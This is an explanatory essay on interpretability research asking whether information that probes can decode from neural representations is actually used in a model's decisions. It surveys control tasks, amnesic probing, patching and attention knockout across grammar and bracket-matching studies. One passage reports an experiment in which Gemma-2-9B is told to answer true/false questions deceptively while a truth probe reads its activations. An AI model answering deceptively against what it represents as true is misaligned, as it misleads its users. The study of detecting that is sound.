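# Does understanding a representation tell us how the system that uses it will decide?

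## What a representation settles about a decision, and what it leaves open

In machine learning, a representation is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input on the way to its output. For example, a network that identifies birds in photographs passes the pixels through a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, and any of these intermediate lists is a representation of the photograph. Representations are also called embeddings or activations. Researchers can now often use them to recover the part of speech of a word, the pose of an object in a picture, or whether a factual statement is true.

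Researchers can't tell what a system will do just from the information they can read in its representation. Suppose an auditor examines a hiring model and finds that she can recover each applicant's sex from the representation. She can't yet conclude that the model discriminates by sex, because another part of the system uses the representation to choose "invite" or "reject", and she hasn't examined that part.

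### The encoder and the consumer

We can split the system into two parts. An encoder f turns an input x into the representation z = f(x), and a consumer h turns z into the decision h(z), usually by computing a score that the system compares with a threshold. Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026) write classifiers in this form in *E-TCAV* and point out that the split is arbitrary, since it can come after any layer. The consumer is most of the network if the split comes early, but it is often only one weighted sum if the split comes just before the last layer.

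*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, defines the user of a representation as "the process or entity that the representation feeds into". Philosophers call this user a "consumer", which may suggest a little person inside the machine who looks at the numbers, but the definition doesn't require one.

Often that process is a new head on a frozen encoder. A developer takes an encoder that someone else has trained, keeps its weights fixed, and trains a small classifier, called the head, on top of it for one task. The head may be a single linear layer. All heads on the same frozen encoder receive the same z for the same input, so whatever researchers learn about z holds for all of them, and any difference in their decisions on that input comes from h.

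A developer may instead fine-tune, which means training the encoder's weights along with the head. This also changes f, so a property that was easy to read may become harder or easier to read. A measurement on the original encoder describes a z that the final system no longer computes.

In a network trained as a whole, the consumer of one layer is the layers after it. For an agent that plays a game or moves through a maze, those later layers carry out a policy, the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it observes. The same training run shaped both the encoder and the consumer, which is some reason to expect them to fit each other. But h is then a long nonlinear computation that nobody can write in one line.

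The same information can matter to one system that uses a representation and not to another. Baker and colleagues note that reusing a model in a new domain requires only that the model contain the right information in a usable format, whatever the original model did with it. A detail that doesn't affect the bird network's own output may be the main influence on the output of another system that reuses its representation.

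### How researchers read a property

The standard tool is a probe, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the procedure. Researchers collect inputs labelled for some property, such as words labelled with their parts of speech. They run the trained model they are studying on these inputs and store its representation z at a chosen layer. They then train a second classifier, the probe, to predict the label from z alone, and score it on fresh examples. A linear probe has a weight vector v and a constant, and it outputs "yes" when v·z plus the constant is above zero.

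If the probe does better than a suitable baseline, the property is decodable. The baseline matters because probes recover a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. A powerful probe can also memorise its training labels, so researchers run control tasks with randomised labels as well.

Belinkov has a more basic reservation, which is that the model and the probe are trained separately. Once researchers have stored the model's representations, the model's own task plays no further part. Replacing the weights in every layer after the probed one with random numbers would not change the probe's accuracy.

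### One representation, two heads

Suppose a representation z consists of two numbers, content and group. Content is whatever ought to matter for the decision, and group is +1 or −1. Two systems share the encoder that produces z, and both accept any applicant whose score is above zero. They differ only in the head, which computes the score from z. Head A computes 2 × content, and head B computes 2 × content + 1.5 × group.

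| Applicant | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| content 0.5, group +1 | 1.0, accept | 2.5, accept |
| content 0.5, group −1 | 1.0, accept | −0.5, reject |
| content 2, group −1 | 4.0, accept | 2.5, accept |

A group probe needs only the sign of the second number, so it is always right in both systems. But the applicant with content 0.5 and group −1 is accepted under head A and rejected under head B. Refining the probe would not reveal which head a system uses, because the probe's input is the same in both.

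Written out, the argument behind the example is short:

1. The decision is h(z).
2. A fact about z therefore bears on the decision only through what h does with z.
3. Many different heads can take the same z, and they disagree on some inputs.
4. So a fact about z, taken alone, leaves the decision open.

In real networks, the decision is h(z) only if z is everything the consumer receives. If researchers take z to be the activations at one word of a sentence, but later layers also draw on the other words, information can reach the decision without passing through z. A and B already establish that many heads fit one z. Still, z alone limits the decision, because every consumer must treat two inputs with the same z alike, and other bounds of this kind also hold for every head.

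A linear head computes w·z plus a constant, where w is the head's weight vector. Moving z a distance ε in the direction v changes the score by ε × (w·v). Training a probe estimates v but gives no information about w. In the toy case, the group direction v is (0, 1), while w is (2, 0) for head A and (2, 1.5) for head B, so w·v is 0 for head A and 1.5 for head B.

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) measured how much a concept influences an image classifier's decisions, such as how much stripes matter when it labels a picture "zebra". They trained a linear classifier to tell the activations of striped images from those of random images, and used the vector v perpendicular to its boundary as the direction for stripes. For each zebra picture, they computed the slope of the zebra score in the direction v. Their measure of influence is the share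 of zebra pictures with a positive slope. The slope depends on the network's later layers, so finding the direction for stripes does not by itself show how stripes affect the zebra score.

For a nonlinear consumer, the slope depends on where z lies. For example, a head might compute content × group. Raising group then raises the score if content is positive, lowers it if content is negative, and does nothing if content is zero. The group probe is still perfect, but group has no single effect on the score. Aslam and colleagues prove that with a linear head the slope is w·v for every input, so the share in Kim and colleagues' measure is always 0 or 1. They also tested how far this simple case extends in practice, using four architectures and five datasets. Up to four layers before the next-to-last one, the measure mostly stayed close to its value at the next-to-last layer (agreement above 0.75,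 where 1 means identical), but it drifted in earlier layers.

The estimate of v can also be wrong. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) gives a toy example in which a concept shifts the activations along the direction (1, 1), but the weight vector of a classifier fitted to detect the concept points in a quite different direction. The classifier's weights are fitted to separate examples, and the direction that separates them best need not be the direction in which the concept moves them. As a result, the product of w and the estimated v can be nonzero even when the true direction is at right angles to w, which would wrongly suggest that the head uses the concept.

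### Changing the representation instead of reading it

To learn how a system uses a representation z, researchers have to change z, run the consumer (the part of the system that uses z), and compare the outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, describes the usual ways of doing this.

Researchers ablate a direction v by subtracting from z its component along v, which leaves z − (z·v / ‖v‖²) v. In the toy case, ablating the group direction sets group to 0. For the applicant with content 0.5 and group −1, head A's score stays at 1.0 and head B's rises from −0.5 to 1.0, which changes head B's decision from rejection to acceptance.

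In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in the property, copy part of the activations from one run into the other, and measure the change in output. If they copy the group value from a +1 applicant's run into the rejected applicant's run, head B's score becomes 2.5.

Steering adds a direction, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations while the network runs. The direction may be a probe's weight vector or the difference between the average activations on two contrasting sets of inputs. Head B accepts the rejected applicant once α exceeds one third. Steering along the group direction has no effect on head A at any value of α.

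These tests are harder to interpret in real networks. A network may hold a second copy of the same information elsewhere, so an ablation may change nothing even though the network uses the property. Barez and colleagues warn about this and about the opposite error, in which the ablation damages neighbouring information and researchers attribute the whole effect to the property they were testing. Steering can also work through pathways that the network doesn't ordinarily use. A positive result is therefore evidence of causal influence but doesn't describe the mechanism, and a null result is even weaker evidence.

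### Decodable, used, decisive

The auditor found that sex can be decoded from the hiring model's representations. To support her conclusion, she also needs to show that the model uses this information and that it affects who gets invited.

Researchers can often decode a variable from a system's internal states without showing that the system uses it. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied recurrent networks that carry two internal states from step to step. Probes could read task variables from these states, but ablating the directions the probes had learned had weak effects on performance, or effects about as large as those of random controls. The networks may use the same variables in some other form, but the probes provided no evidence of this.

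A consumer uses a property if changing that property in the representation, with all else fixed, changes the consumer's output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a 2024 Google language model. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and used a probe known to read truth from its activations. With a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as a sum of many features, they ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each. The top 100 features on each list had 12 in common. Chance would give fewer than one, so the lists are related, but only loosely.

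They then removed features from the top of both lists, which flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. The probe's reading, by contrast, shifted about five times as much when they removed the probe-only features as when they removed the shared ones.

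Part of this contrast is built in, because the shared features had to rank high on sensitivity to get into their group. The contrast also shrinks in a stricter check, where the researchers ranked features on one half of the data and ablated them on the other. Ablating the shared features flipped 12.2 percent of answers and ablating the probe-only features flipped 8.5 percent, so the probe-only features do have some effect. The low overlap is more informative than the contrast, because it means that someone who picked features by their alignment with the probe would mostly have picked the wrong ones.

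A property is decisive in a given case if changing it would change the decision. Calling a property decisive is a stronger claim than saying the system uses it, and it applies to individual cases rather than to the whole system. Head B uses group for every applicant, and moving anyone from −1 to +1 adds 3 points to the score. But this changes the decision only for applicants whose content lies between −0.75 and 0.75. At content 2, for example, head B accepts applicants from both groups. The number of applicants whose decision would change therefore depends on their content as well as on the weights. In Gemma, too, the most effective ablation reported for these sets left the answer unchanged on nearly three quarters of the statements.

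Neuroscientists faced a version of this problem well before anyone probed a language model. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pragmatic criterion taken from the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022), among others. A pattern of activity represents something insofar as researchers can reliably decode that thing from the pattern and intervening on the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way. Activity in the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, meets both conditions. Scans show that it distinguishes faces from other objects. Baker and colleagues cite studies in which electrical stimulation of the area made people see face-like images, and others in which damage to it impaired face recognition but spared other visual abilities.

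The criterion requires that information be decodable from a pattern and that the system use that pattern. It doesn't require that the pattern determine the outcome in any particular case. A system can also compute correctly using information that outsiders can't decode. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, a technique for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. The information is present at every step and the calculation depends on it, but the designers chose the format so that outsiders couldn't read it. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a property plays no part in the computation.

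### Trained heads are not arbitrary heads

Head B looks contrived, and real heads are produced by training. If group adds nothing to the prediction of the labels once content is available, training will probably give it little weight, and something close to head A is a fair guess. If the labels record past decisions that favoured one group, head B is the better guess. Someone who knows both z and the training data may therefore know quite a lot about h. Baker and colleagues call it reasonable to assume that information that is present, relevant and easy to decode is probably used, though they add that the assumption sometimes fails.

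More general pressures may act in the same direction. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical purposes, and Lampinen and colleagues take this as a hint that practical constraints push learning systems towards simpler formats. Limits on what a network can compute efficiently, and on what its training tends to produce, could rule out most of the heads that are possible in principle.

But training can also leave the choice open. Suppose that in the training data every applicant with positive content belongs to group +1 and every applicant with negative content to group −1. Heads A and B then classify every training example the same way, so their training errors cannot distinguish them. They disagree on the applicant with content 0.5 and group −1, a combination absent from the training data. Which head training produces then depends on other factors, such as the loss function or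 how strongly each number varies across the examples. How far data and training narrow the choice in real systems is an empirical question, which the following cases test, beginning with grammar in language models.

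## Grammar in language models: what probes find and what the model relies on

Much of the argument over what probes can show has concerned grammar. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, covers 147 studies that use probes to look for syntax in language models. Grammar is a good test case because linguists have already labelled large collections of text, and because predicting words clearly depends on it. After "the keys to the cabinet", a good model should favour "are" over "is". It is much less clear that the model makes this choice using the same information that a probe recovers.

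### A probe can learn the task by itself

By 2019, probes could recover parts of speech with more than 97 percent accuracy. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of this accuracy came from the representation, since a probe might identify each word from its vector and memorise the word's usual label.

To measure this, they built control tasks by giving every word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, so that "cat" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it occurred. A probe can predict these tags only by memorising the tag for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

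On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on real tags and 71.2 on random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe could have reached its slightly higher score on real tags largely by memorising.

Selectivity also complicates comparisons between layers. The linear probe did slightly better on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps the probe but reveals little about grammar. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags depends only on the probe. Hewitt and Liang's results support this objection, since the linear probe's accuracy on random tags was 71.2 on the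 first layer and 65.2 on the second, so it depends on the representation too.

Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to hidden states along a chain of reasoning, with random labels that depend on position. But selectivity, like probe accuracy, does not show whether the model uses what the probe found.

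### Tense that could not help

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) made a property useless for a task and checked whether probes could still find it. The task was natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. They started with a standard collection of about 393,000 training pairs and kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varies in this set, so it can't help a network choose between the three answers. They built similar sets in which every subject was singular (102,452 pairs) or every direct object was singular (43,178 pairs).

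For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples in which the property did vary. They then froze all the encoders and trained probes on a separate set of sentences that included both values of the property. The words that carried the property differed between the probes' training and test sentences, so the probes could not succeed by memorising those words.

The probes scored almost the same whether or not the property had varied in training. For a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, the tense probe scored 82.9 percent when tense had varied and 82.8 when it had not. The scores were 79.5 and 78.8 for subject number, and 76.1 and 75.5 for object number. Guessing would score 50. Across four network designs and three properties, holding the property constant lowered the probe's score by at most about 2.6 points.

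Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the tense probe's accuracy on the same network fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent (here with the full training set). This was still above chance, and again about the same whether or not tense had varied. In an artificial task, the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. Probes could detect the "c" well above chance, although it was noise. Smaller networks retained less information about it.

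So high probe accuracy doesn't show that the training task required the probed property. But the experiment doesn't quite show that the networks ignored tense, because a network trained only on the past tense might respond oddly to the present, and nobody changed tense inside the representation to find out.

### Removing a property and measuring the loss

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, made that kind of change. They studied BERT, a Google model from 2018 that predicts words from the context on both sides. BERT's last layer represents each word as a vector h of 768 numbers, and an output layer turns h into a prediction. Their procedure for removing a property is called iterative nullspace projection:

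1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from h. Its weights form a matrix W with one row per label.
2. Replace h with its projection onto the nullspace of W, the set of vectors that W maps to zero. If the rows of W are independent, the new vector is h − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wh. The probe now gives every word the same scores.
3. Train a new probe on the projected vectors. It will often succeed, because the same information can lie along many directions. Project again, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the commonest label.
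4. Pass the final vectors to BERT's output layer and measure how well it predicts words.
5. Do the same after removing an equal number of random directions.

Step 5 matters because removing hundreds of directions would damage any representation. The model counts as using the property only if removing it does more harm than removing random directions. All figures in the table are percentages except the number of directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%.

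| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role (41 labels) | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine part of speech (45) | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech (12) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity (19) | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase (2) | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
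| End of a phrase (2) | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but unused. Probes found them easily, but removing them from BERT's last layer did not reduce accuracy. BERT may use them earlier, since removing them from some middle layers reduced accuracy slightly.

Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and loss in word prediction was close to zero (about 0.09 in size, where 1 is a perfect match). Six properties are too few to establish much. The loss is also confounded with the number of directions removed, because both put the properties in exactly the same order. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance for this reason.

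In the runs above, BERT could see the word it had to predict, which explains the 94 percent. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy was 57 percent before they removed anything. Removing the coarse part of speech lowered it to 33 percent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 55. Accuracy fell most on small grammatical words, from 78 to 4 percent on conjunctions and from 82 to 17 on determiners, compared with 43 to 34 on nouns. This difference makes sense, since knowing that a word is a conjunction narrows the options far more than knowing that it is a noun. In the sentences the researchers inspected, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". For grammatical roles, however, targeted and random removal both left accuracy at 4.7 percent, so the test with hidden words gave no evidence that BERT uses them.

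### What else the removal takes out

Projection removes whatever the probe has learned, which may include more than the property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can put weight on other features that correlate with the property, even when the property has its own separate coordinates in the representation and these alone allow perfect classification.

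The hiring example from the previous section shows why. Suppose we train the probe for group on some applicants with content 1 and group +1, and others with content −1 and group −1. Group alone separates them perfectly. But many training methods favour the boundary furthest from the nearest examples, which here is at right angles to (1, 1), not to the true group direction (0, 1). If we project out (1, 1), content becomes (content − group) / 2.

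The removal changes head A's score from 2 × content to content − group. The applicant with content 0.5 and group +1 falls from 1.0 to −0.5 and is now rejected. Head A ignored group until the removal mixed it into the content coordinate, but someone running an amnesic test would conclude that head A had used group all along.

Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained classifiers. They trained classifiers only on examples where a given property had the same value, so that the classifiers wouldn't rely on it. Removing that property should then have made no difference. One classifier judged whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "never". Iterative projection eventually reduced this classifier to guessing whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the removal. Stopping early didn't solve the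 problem, because in an artificial task it could leave the classifier relying on the property more than before.

Removing random directions as a comparison doesn't protect against this error, because random directions don't single out the correlated features. As a further check, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but only to 74 percent for grammatical roles. They acknowledge that accuracy could recover even if the projection also removed unrelated information, because the retrained layer can compensate.

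Later methods remove far fewer directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments. For each label, mean projection takes the difference between the average vector of words with that label and the average of all other words, then removes these directions in a single step. For grammatical roles, it removed 41 directions, as did LEACE, a method that provably removes all linear information about a property. The iterative method needed 779 in the paper's rerun.

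| Property removed | Iterative projection | Random, same number | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

The figures are again percentages of words that BERT predicted correctly, with a baseline of 94.1. In the rerun, iterative projection failed the control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions lowered accuracy more than removing targeted ones. With the gentler methods, removing the same small number of random directions left accuracy at 93.7 or higher, so all three properties passed. However, the loss for grammatical roles shrank from about 85 points to between 7 and 15, which means most of the original loss came from damage to other information.

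The gentler methods don't fully solve the problem Kumar and colleagues raised. In the hiring example, the difference between the two group averages also points along (1, 1), so mean projection would lead to the same mistake. Removing fewer directions does less incidental harm, but it can't separate a property from its correlates if they always occur together in the data. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also lacked the data to retest phrase boundaries. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared the leading methods and found that all of them involve a tradeoff between removing a property completely and preserving other information. Changing a property to a different value was more reliable than deleting it.

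*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT on making verbs agree with their subjects, a task that requires grammatical number, and found that the model does rely on a linear encoding of singular and plural. BERT encodes number separately for nouns and for verbs, so a researcher who tested only one encoding could miss the role of the other.

### Do better syntax probes mean better grammar?

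A probe's accuracy might predict how well a model handles grammar even if it doesn't reveal the mechanism. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their main probe recovers a sentence's dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. The probe learns a matrix B such that ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² approximates the number of links between words i and j, where hᵢ and hⱼ are the model's representations of those words. The researchers build a tree from these distances and measure the share of links that are correct.

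They compared this score with results on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar, such as "donate" versus "donates" after a plural subject. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Across the 32 models, the scores of three syntax probes explained at most 5 percent of the variation in BLiMP accuracy, and none of the relationships was statistically significant.

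Only one of the 13 areas of grammar in BLiMP, the agreement of words like "himself" with the noun they refer to, showed a significant relationship. That may be a coincidence, because a control probe trained to recover similarities in word meaning, not syntax, predicted accuracy on irregular word forms.

Agarwal and colleagues seem to go too far in suggesting that their result pre-empts the question of whether models use the probed information. If all 32 models represented syntax about equally well and all relied on it, the scores would still not correlate. The models' BLiMP accuracies do lie close together, mostly between 78 and 86 percent.

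The comparisons within each model are harder to explain away. For four difficult sets of pairs, the researchers checked whether the probe had found the link the model would need, such as the one between subject and verb. On three of the four sets, the probe and test results matched (link found and test passed, or link missed and test failed) only 40 to 60 percent of the time in most models. Knowing that the probe had found the right link would therefore have been little help in predicting whether the model would get that sentence right.

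*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) suggests that the mismatch varies with the grammatical construction. Probes for grammaticality itself generally did worse on BLiMP than the models' own probabilities, but on some kinds of sentence they did better in nearly every model. For those sentences, the representation seems to contain a distinction that the model's probabilities reflect only weakly.

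### Who is leaving?

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, looked for such cases with sentences like "John told Mary to leave" and "John promised Mary to leave". The person leaving is Mary in the first sentence and John in the second. A model that picked the nearest noun would get "told" right and "promised" wrong. They tested seven models on 48 sentences in English, Chinese and German, half of each type.

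The largest gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's was in a small Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) that was instruction-tuned, meaning further trained to follow requests. Asked who leaves in the "promised" sentences, the model answered 6 of 24 correctly (25 percent), while a linear probe on its hidden states reached 90 percent. In the 14-billion-parameter version, the probe was perfect, but the model chose the right paraphrase of these sentences only 58 percent of the time.

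Two of the paper's own checks weaken this account. One addresses the concern behind control tasks. Because the verb determines the answer, a probe can succeed by learning which verbs go with which answer. When the researchers tested probes on verbs absent from the probes' training data, accuracy held up only in the 14-billion-parameter model. In the six smaller models, the probes for "promised" sentences depended heavily on recognising the verb.

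For the other check, the researchers averaged over both orders of the answer options. The large model's accuracy on "promised" sentences was then 94 or 96 percent, depending on the answer format, which leaves little gap to explain. But another scoring method gave 50 percent, so the large model's gap depends on how the model is tested, although its probe is sound. The small model's gap is persistent, but its probe is doubtful.

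The interventions give more direct evidence. In the small instruction-tuned model, Lu and colleagues steered the hidden states along the probe's direction, at strengths up to five times the normal spread. This corrected none of the 18 wrong answers on "promised" sentences and changed none of the 14 right answers on "told" sentences to wrong ones. Steering along a direction computed from class averages did no better. The model's answers evidently don't depend on the direction the probe found. But in this model that direction may largely encode the verb, so the result doesn't show that the model fails to use information about who leaves.

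They then patched whole hidden states at the two nouns and the verb from one sentence into another. They measured how much more often this corrected a wrong answer when the states came from a correctly answered sentence than from a wrongly answered one. In two models without instruction tuning, this advantage peaked at or near the probe's best layer, at 21 and 24 percentage points. In the small instruction-tuned model, it peaked at 37 points in layer 26, ten layers after the probe's best layer, and was slightly negative at layer 20. In the large model, it also peaked ten layers after the probe's best layer, at 19 points.

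Lu and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning moves the usable form of the information to later layers. Four models are limited evidence for that, and a whole hidden state contains more than who is leaving, including anything else that helped the model answer the other sentence correctly. The patching does show where changing the state can alter the answer, and in the instruction-tuned models this was not at the layer where the probe performed best.

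## Bracket matching in small transformers: testing use by intervention

It is hard to say exactly what a language model needs to know to predict the next word of English text. In an artificial language with a few fixed rules, researchers can work out which facts determine the correct answer at every point. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks on strings of brackets. They used probes to see what the networks' representations contained, then removed or blocked parts of the computation to see what the networks relied on.

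### The language and the networks

In a balanced string, each closing bracket matches the latest bracket that is still open, so `([{}])` is balanced and `([)]` is not. Three variables describe the structure. Depth is the number of brackets still open, which in `([{}])` is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 after each symbol. Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. The top of the stack is the most recently opened bracket that is still open. After `([{` it is `{`, and after `}` closes that bracket, it is `[`.

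Only the top of the stack determines which closing bracket is allowed next. Knowing the depth is not enough, because `([` and `[(` both have depth 2 but need different closing brackets next.

The networks were two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer. For each position, an attention head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then mixes in information from them in proportion to the weights. Information moves between positions only through attention heads. Each symbol's representation had at most 64 numbers, and the largest network had about 138,000 parameters.

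The basic strings used 20 types of bracket and went up to 10 levels deep. Four harder versions used up to 40 types and 18 levels. The main score was long-distance accuracy, the share of closing brackets the network got right, counting only those whose partner was at least ten positions back. It was above 98 percent for every network on the basic strings and above 99.8 percent for those on the harder versions.

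### All three variables are readable, to different degrees

Sharma and colleagues call all three variables "strongly decodable", which overstates the result for distance. In the basic 64-number network, the distance probe's predictions correlated at 0.35 with the true values, but their squared error was larger than always guessing the average would have produced. The depth probe did better, with a correlation of 0.67, and in the harder networks it explained 71 to 89 percent of the variation in depth. On strings longer or deeper than those in training, both probes did worse than guessing the average.

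The top of the stack was far easier to find. At a closing bracket, the second layer's attention head put at least 98 percent of its weight on the matching opening bracket, compared with about 1.3 percent if the weight had been spread evenly. An ordinary probe on the representation also identified the bracket's type every time.

### Removing directions and blocking a link

Removing the depth probe's directions from the representation left the accuracy of the harder networks unchanged, as did removing the distance probe's directions.

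To test the top of the stack, the researchers used attention knockout, which blocks one link between two positions. They set the attention score for the matching opening bracket to minus infinity, so its weight became zero and the head spread its attention over the other positions. Long-distance accuracy in the harder networks fell by 0.967 on average, on a scale where 1 means every bracket is right. Blocking a random link lowered it by 0.014.

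The remaining accuracy was close to chance, at 4.6 percent with 20 bracket types, 3.3 percent with 30, and 2.2 and 2.7 percent in the two networks with 40. A random link is a weak comparison because it usually had carried almost no weight. But the fall to chance is hard to explain unless the networks get the bracket's type through the blocked link.

Activation patching showed that information about the opening bracket's type reaches the closing position through the second layer's attention. The researchers changed an opening bracket to another type and kept the cases where the network then got the closing bracket wrong. They copied activations at the closing position from the original run into the altered one. Copying activations from before the second layer's attention corrected essentially none of the errors, while copying them from after it corrected all of them.

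The researchers acknowledge that the perfect score is guaranteed. After the last attention step, the answer depends only on the activations at the closing position, so restoring them restores the answer. Restoring them at earlier points failed, which is more informative because it means the bracket type had not yet reached that position. One further training run produced an equally accurate network that did the matching in its first layer, so this late arrival was not inevitable.

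Sharma and colleagues repeated the design with simple English sentences in which up to three distracting phrases separated the subject from the verb. Four networks of the same size chose between singular and plural verbs with more than 99 percent accuracy. Blocking the second layer's link from verb to subject reduced three of them to chance accuracy. The fourth also routed some of the information through its first layer and failed only when the researchers blocked both links.

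The replication supports the finding about attention better than the finding about unused information. The subject's grammatical number was readable, but the networks also needed it. The researchers report that a probe for the number of distracting phrases failed on new kinds of sentences, but they don't report removing that information.

### What "no effect" means here

The probes for depth and distance read the output of the final layer. If the researchers removed the directions there too, as their description suggests, the network had already matched the brackets by then, and the removal could only affect the output layer. The result would then show that the output layer can predict the right bracket without depth or distance, but not that the network never uses them.

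One of the paper's appendices suggests that the network does use these directions earlier. An attention head computes its weights by comparing a query vector from one position with key vectors from others. When the researchers removed the parts of the queries and keys along 8 of the probe's directions, the weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78. Removing 32 directions reduced it by 0.89. Sharma and colleagues accept that the decoded geometry takes part in the matching.

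However, they report no comparison with random directions for this test, and removing random directions from these networks can do a lot of damage. The next table gives the loss in long-distance accuracy, in percentage points, when they removed directions from the 64-number representation.

| Directions removed | Distance probe's directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 30.1 |
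| 8 | 1.5 | 48.5 |
| 16 | 31.6 | 62.5 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 75.1 |

In every row, removing random directions did more harm than removing distance, so distance fails the test from amnesic probing. But the two removals may differ in size. A random direction overlaps a little with everything the network stores, while the activations may hardly vary along a probe's direction. *DecodeShare* (2026) therefore matches its control directions on both their number and how much of the activations they remove, whereas Sharma and colleagues matched only the number.

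They also argue that the table rules out a use of distance spread over many directions. That claim is too strong, because removing 16 of the probe's directions lowered accuracy by 31.6 points on average. The standard deviation was 44.7 points, so some runs lost most of their accuracy and others lost little.

The top of the stack provides a check on the removal method. The final representation must contain all the information the output layer uses to predict the right bracket, including its type. Yet when the researchers removed the direction that their probe had found for the top of the stack, accuracy fell much less than under knockout. They take this to mean that the network uses the variable in its attention pattern rather than in the representation, but it is more likely that the removal left enough of the information behind. If the method can miss a variable that the network must be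 using, its null results for depth and distance are weak evidence.

### Information stored more than once

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows how this can happen with a two-number representation. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no fact y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y). The output changes if the later computation reads the first number and stays the same if it reads the second. A new probe can still recover y in both cases, so neither result shows whether the network needs y.

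Jiang found both patterns in trained networks. In one task, the networks reported the depth of a bracket string. Removing the probe's direction reduced the networks' accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe fitted after the removal read depth as well as the original had. In the other task, the networks tracked whether a string of zeros and ones had so far contained an odd number of ones. Removing the direction had little effect here, and a new probe again recovered the answer.

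Jiang then kept removing directions until no linear probe could beat chance. Two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 percent of their accuracy relative to chance, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3 percent. The models needed information that had seemed unused when Jiang removed only one direction. These results don't contradict Sharma and colleagues, because depth was the answer in Jiang's bracket task, so the networks had to compute it.

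Fitting a new probe after a removal takes little work and checks whether the information is still readable. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a study of probes for truth in a language model, found that the targeted information was still readable after removal at one layer, with scores between 0.91 and 1.00. It therefore drew no conclusion from the removal about whether the model used that information.

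### Larger models and other tasks

Sharma and colleagues name two limits of their study: the networks are tiny, and both tasks amount to finding one matching symbol, which favours a single attention link. A third limit is the scoring, because long-distance accuracy measures whether the network picks the right type of bracket, which depth doesn't determine. Depth matters for other predictions, such as whether the string can end or has reached its maximum depth, and a score for those might have given a different result.

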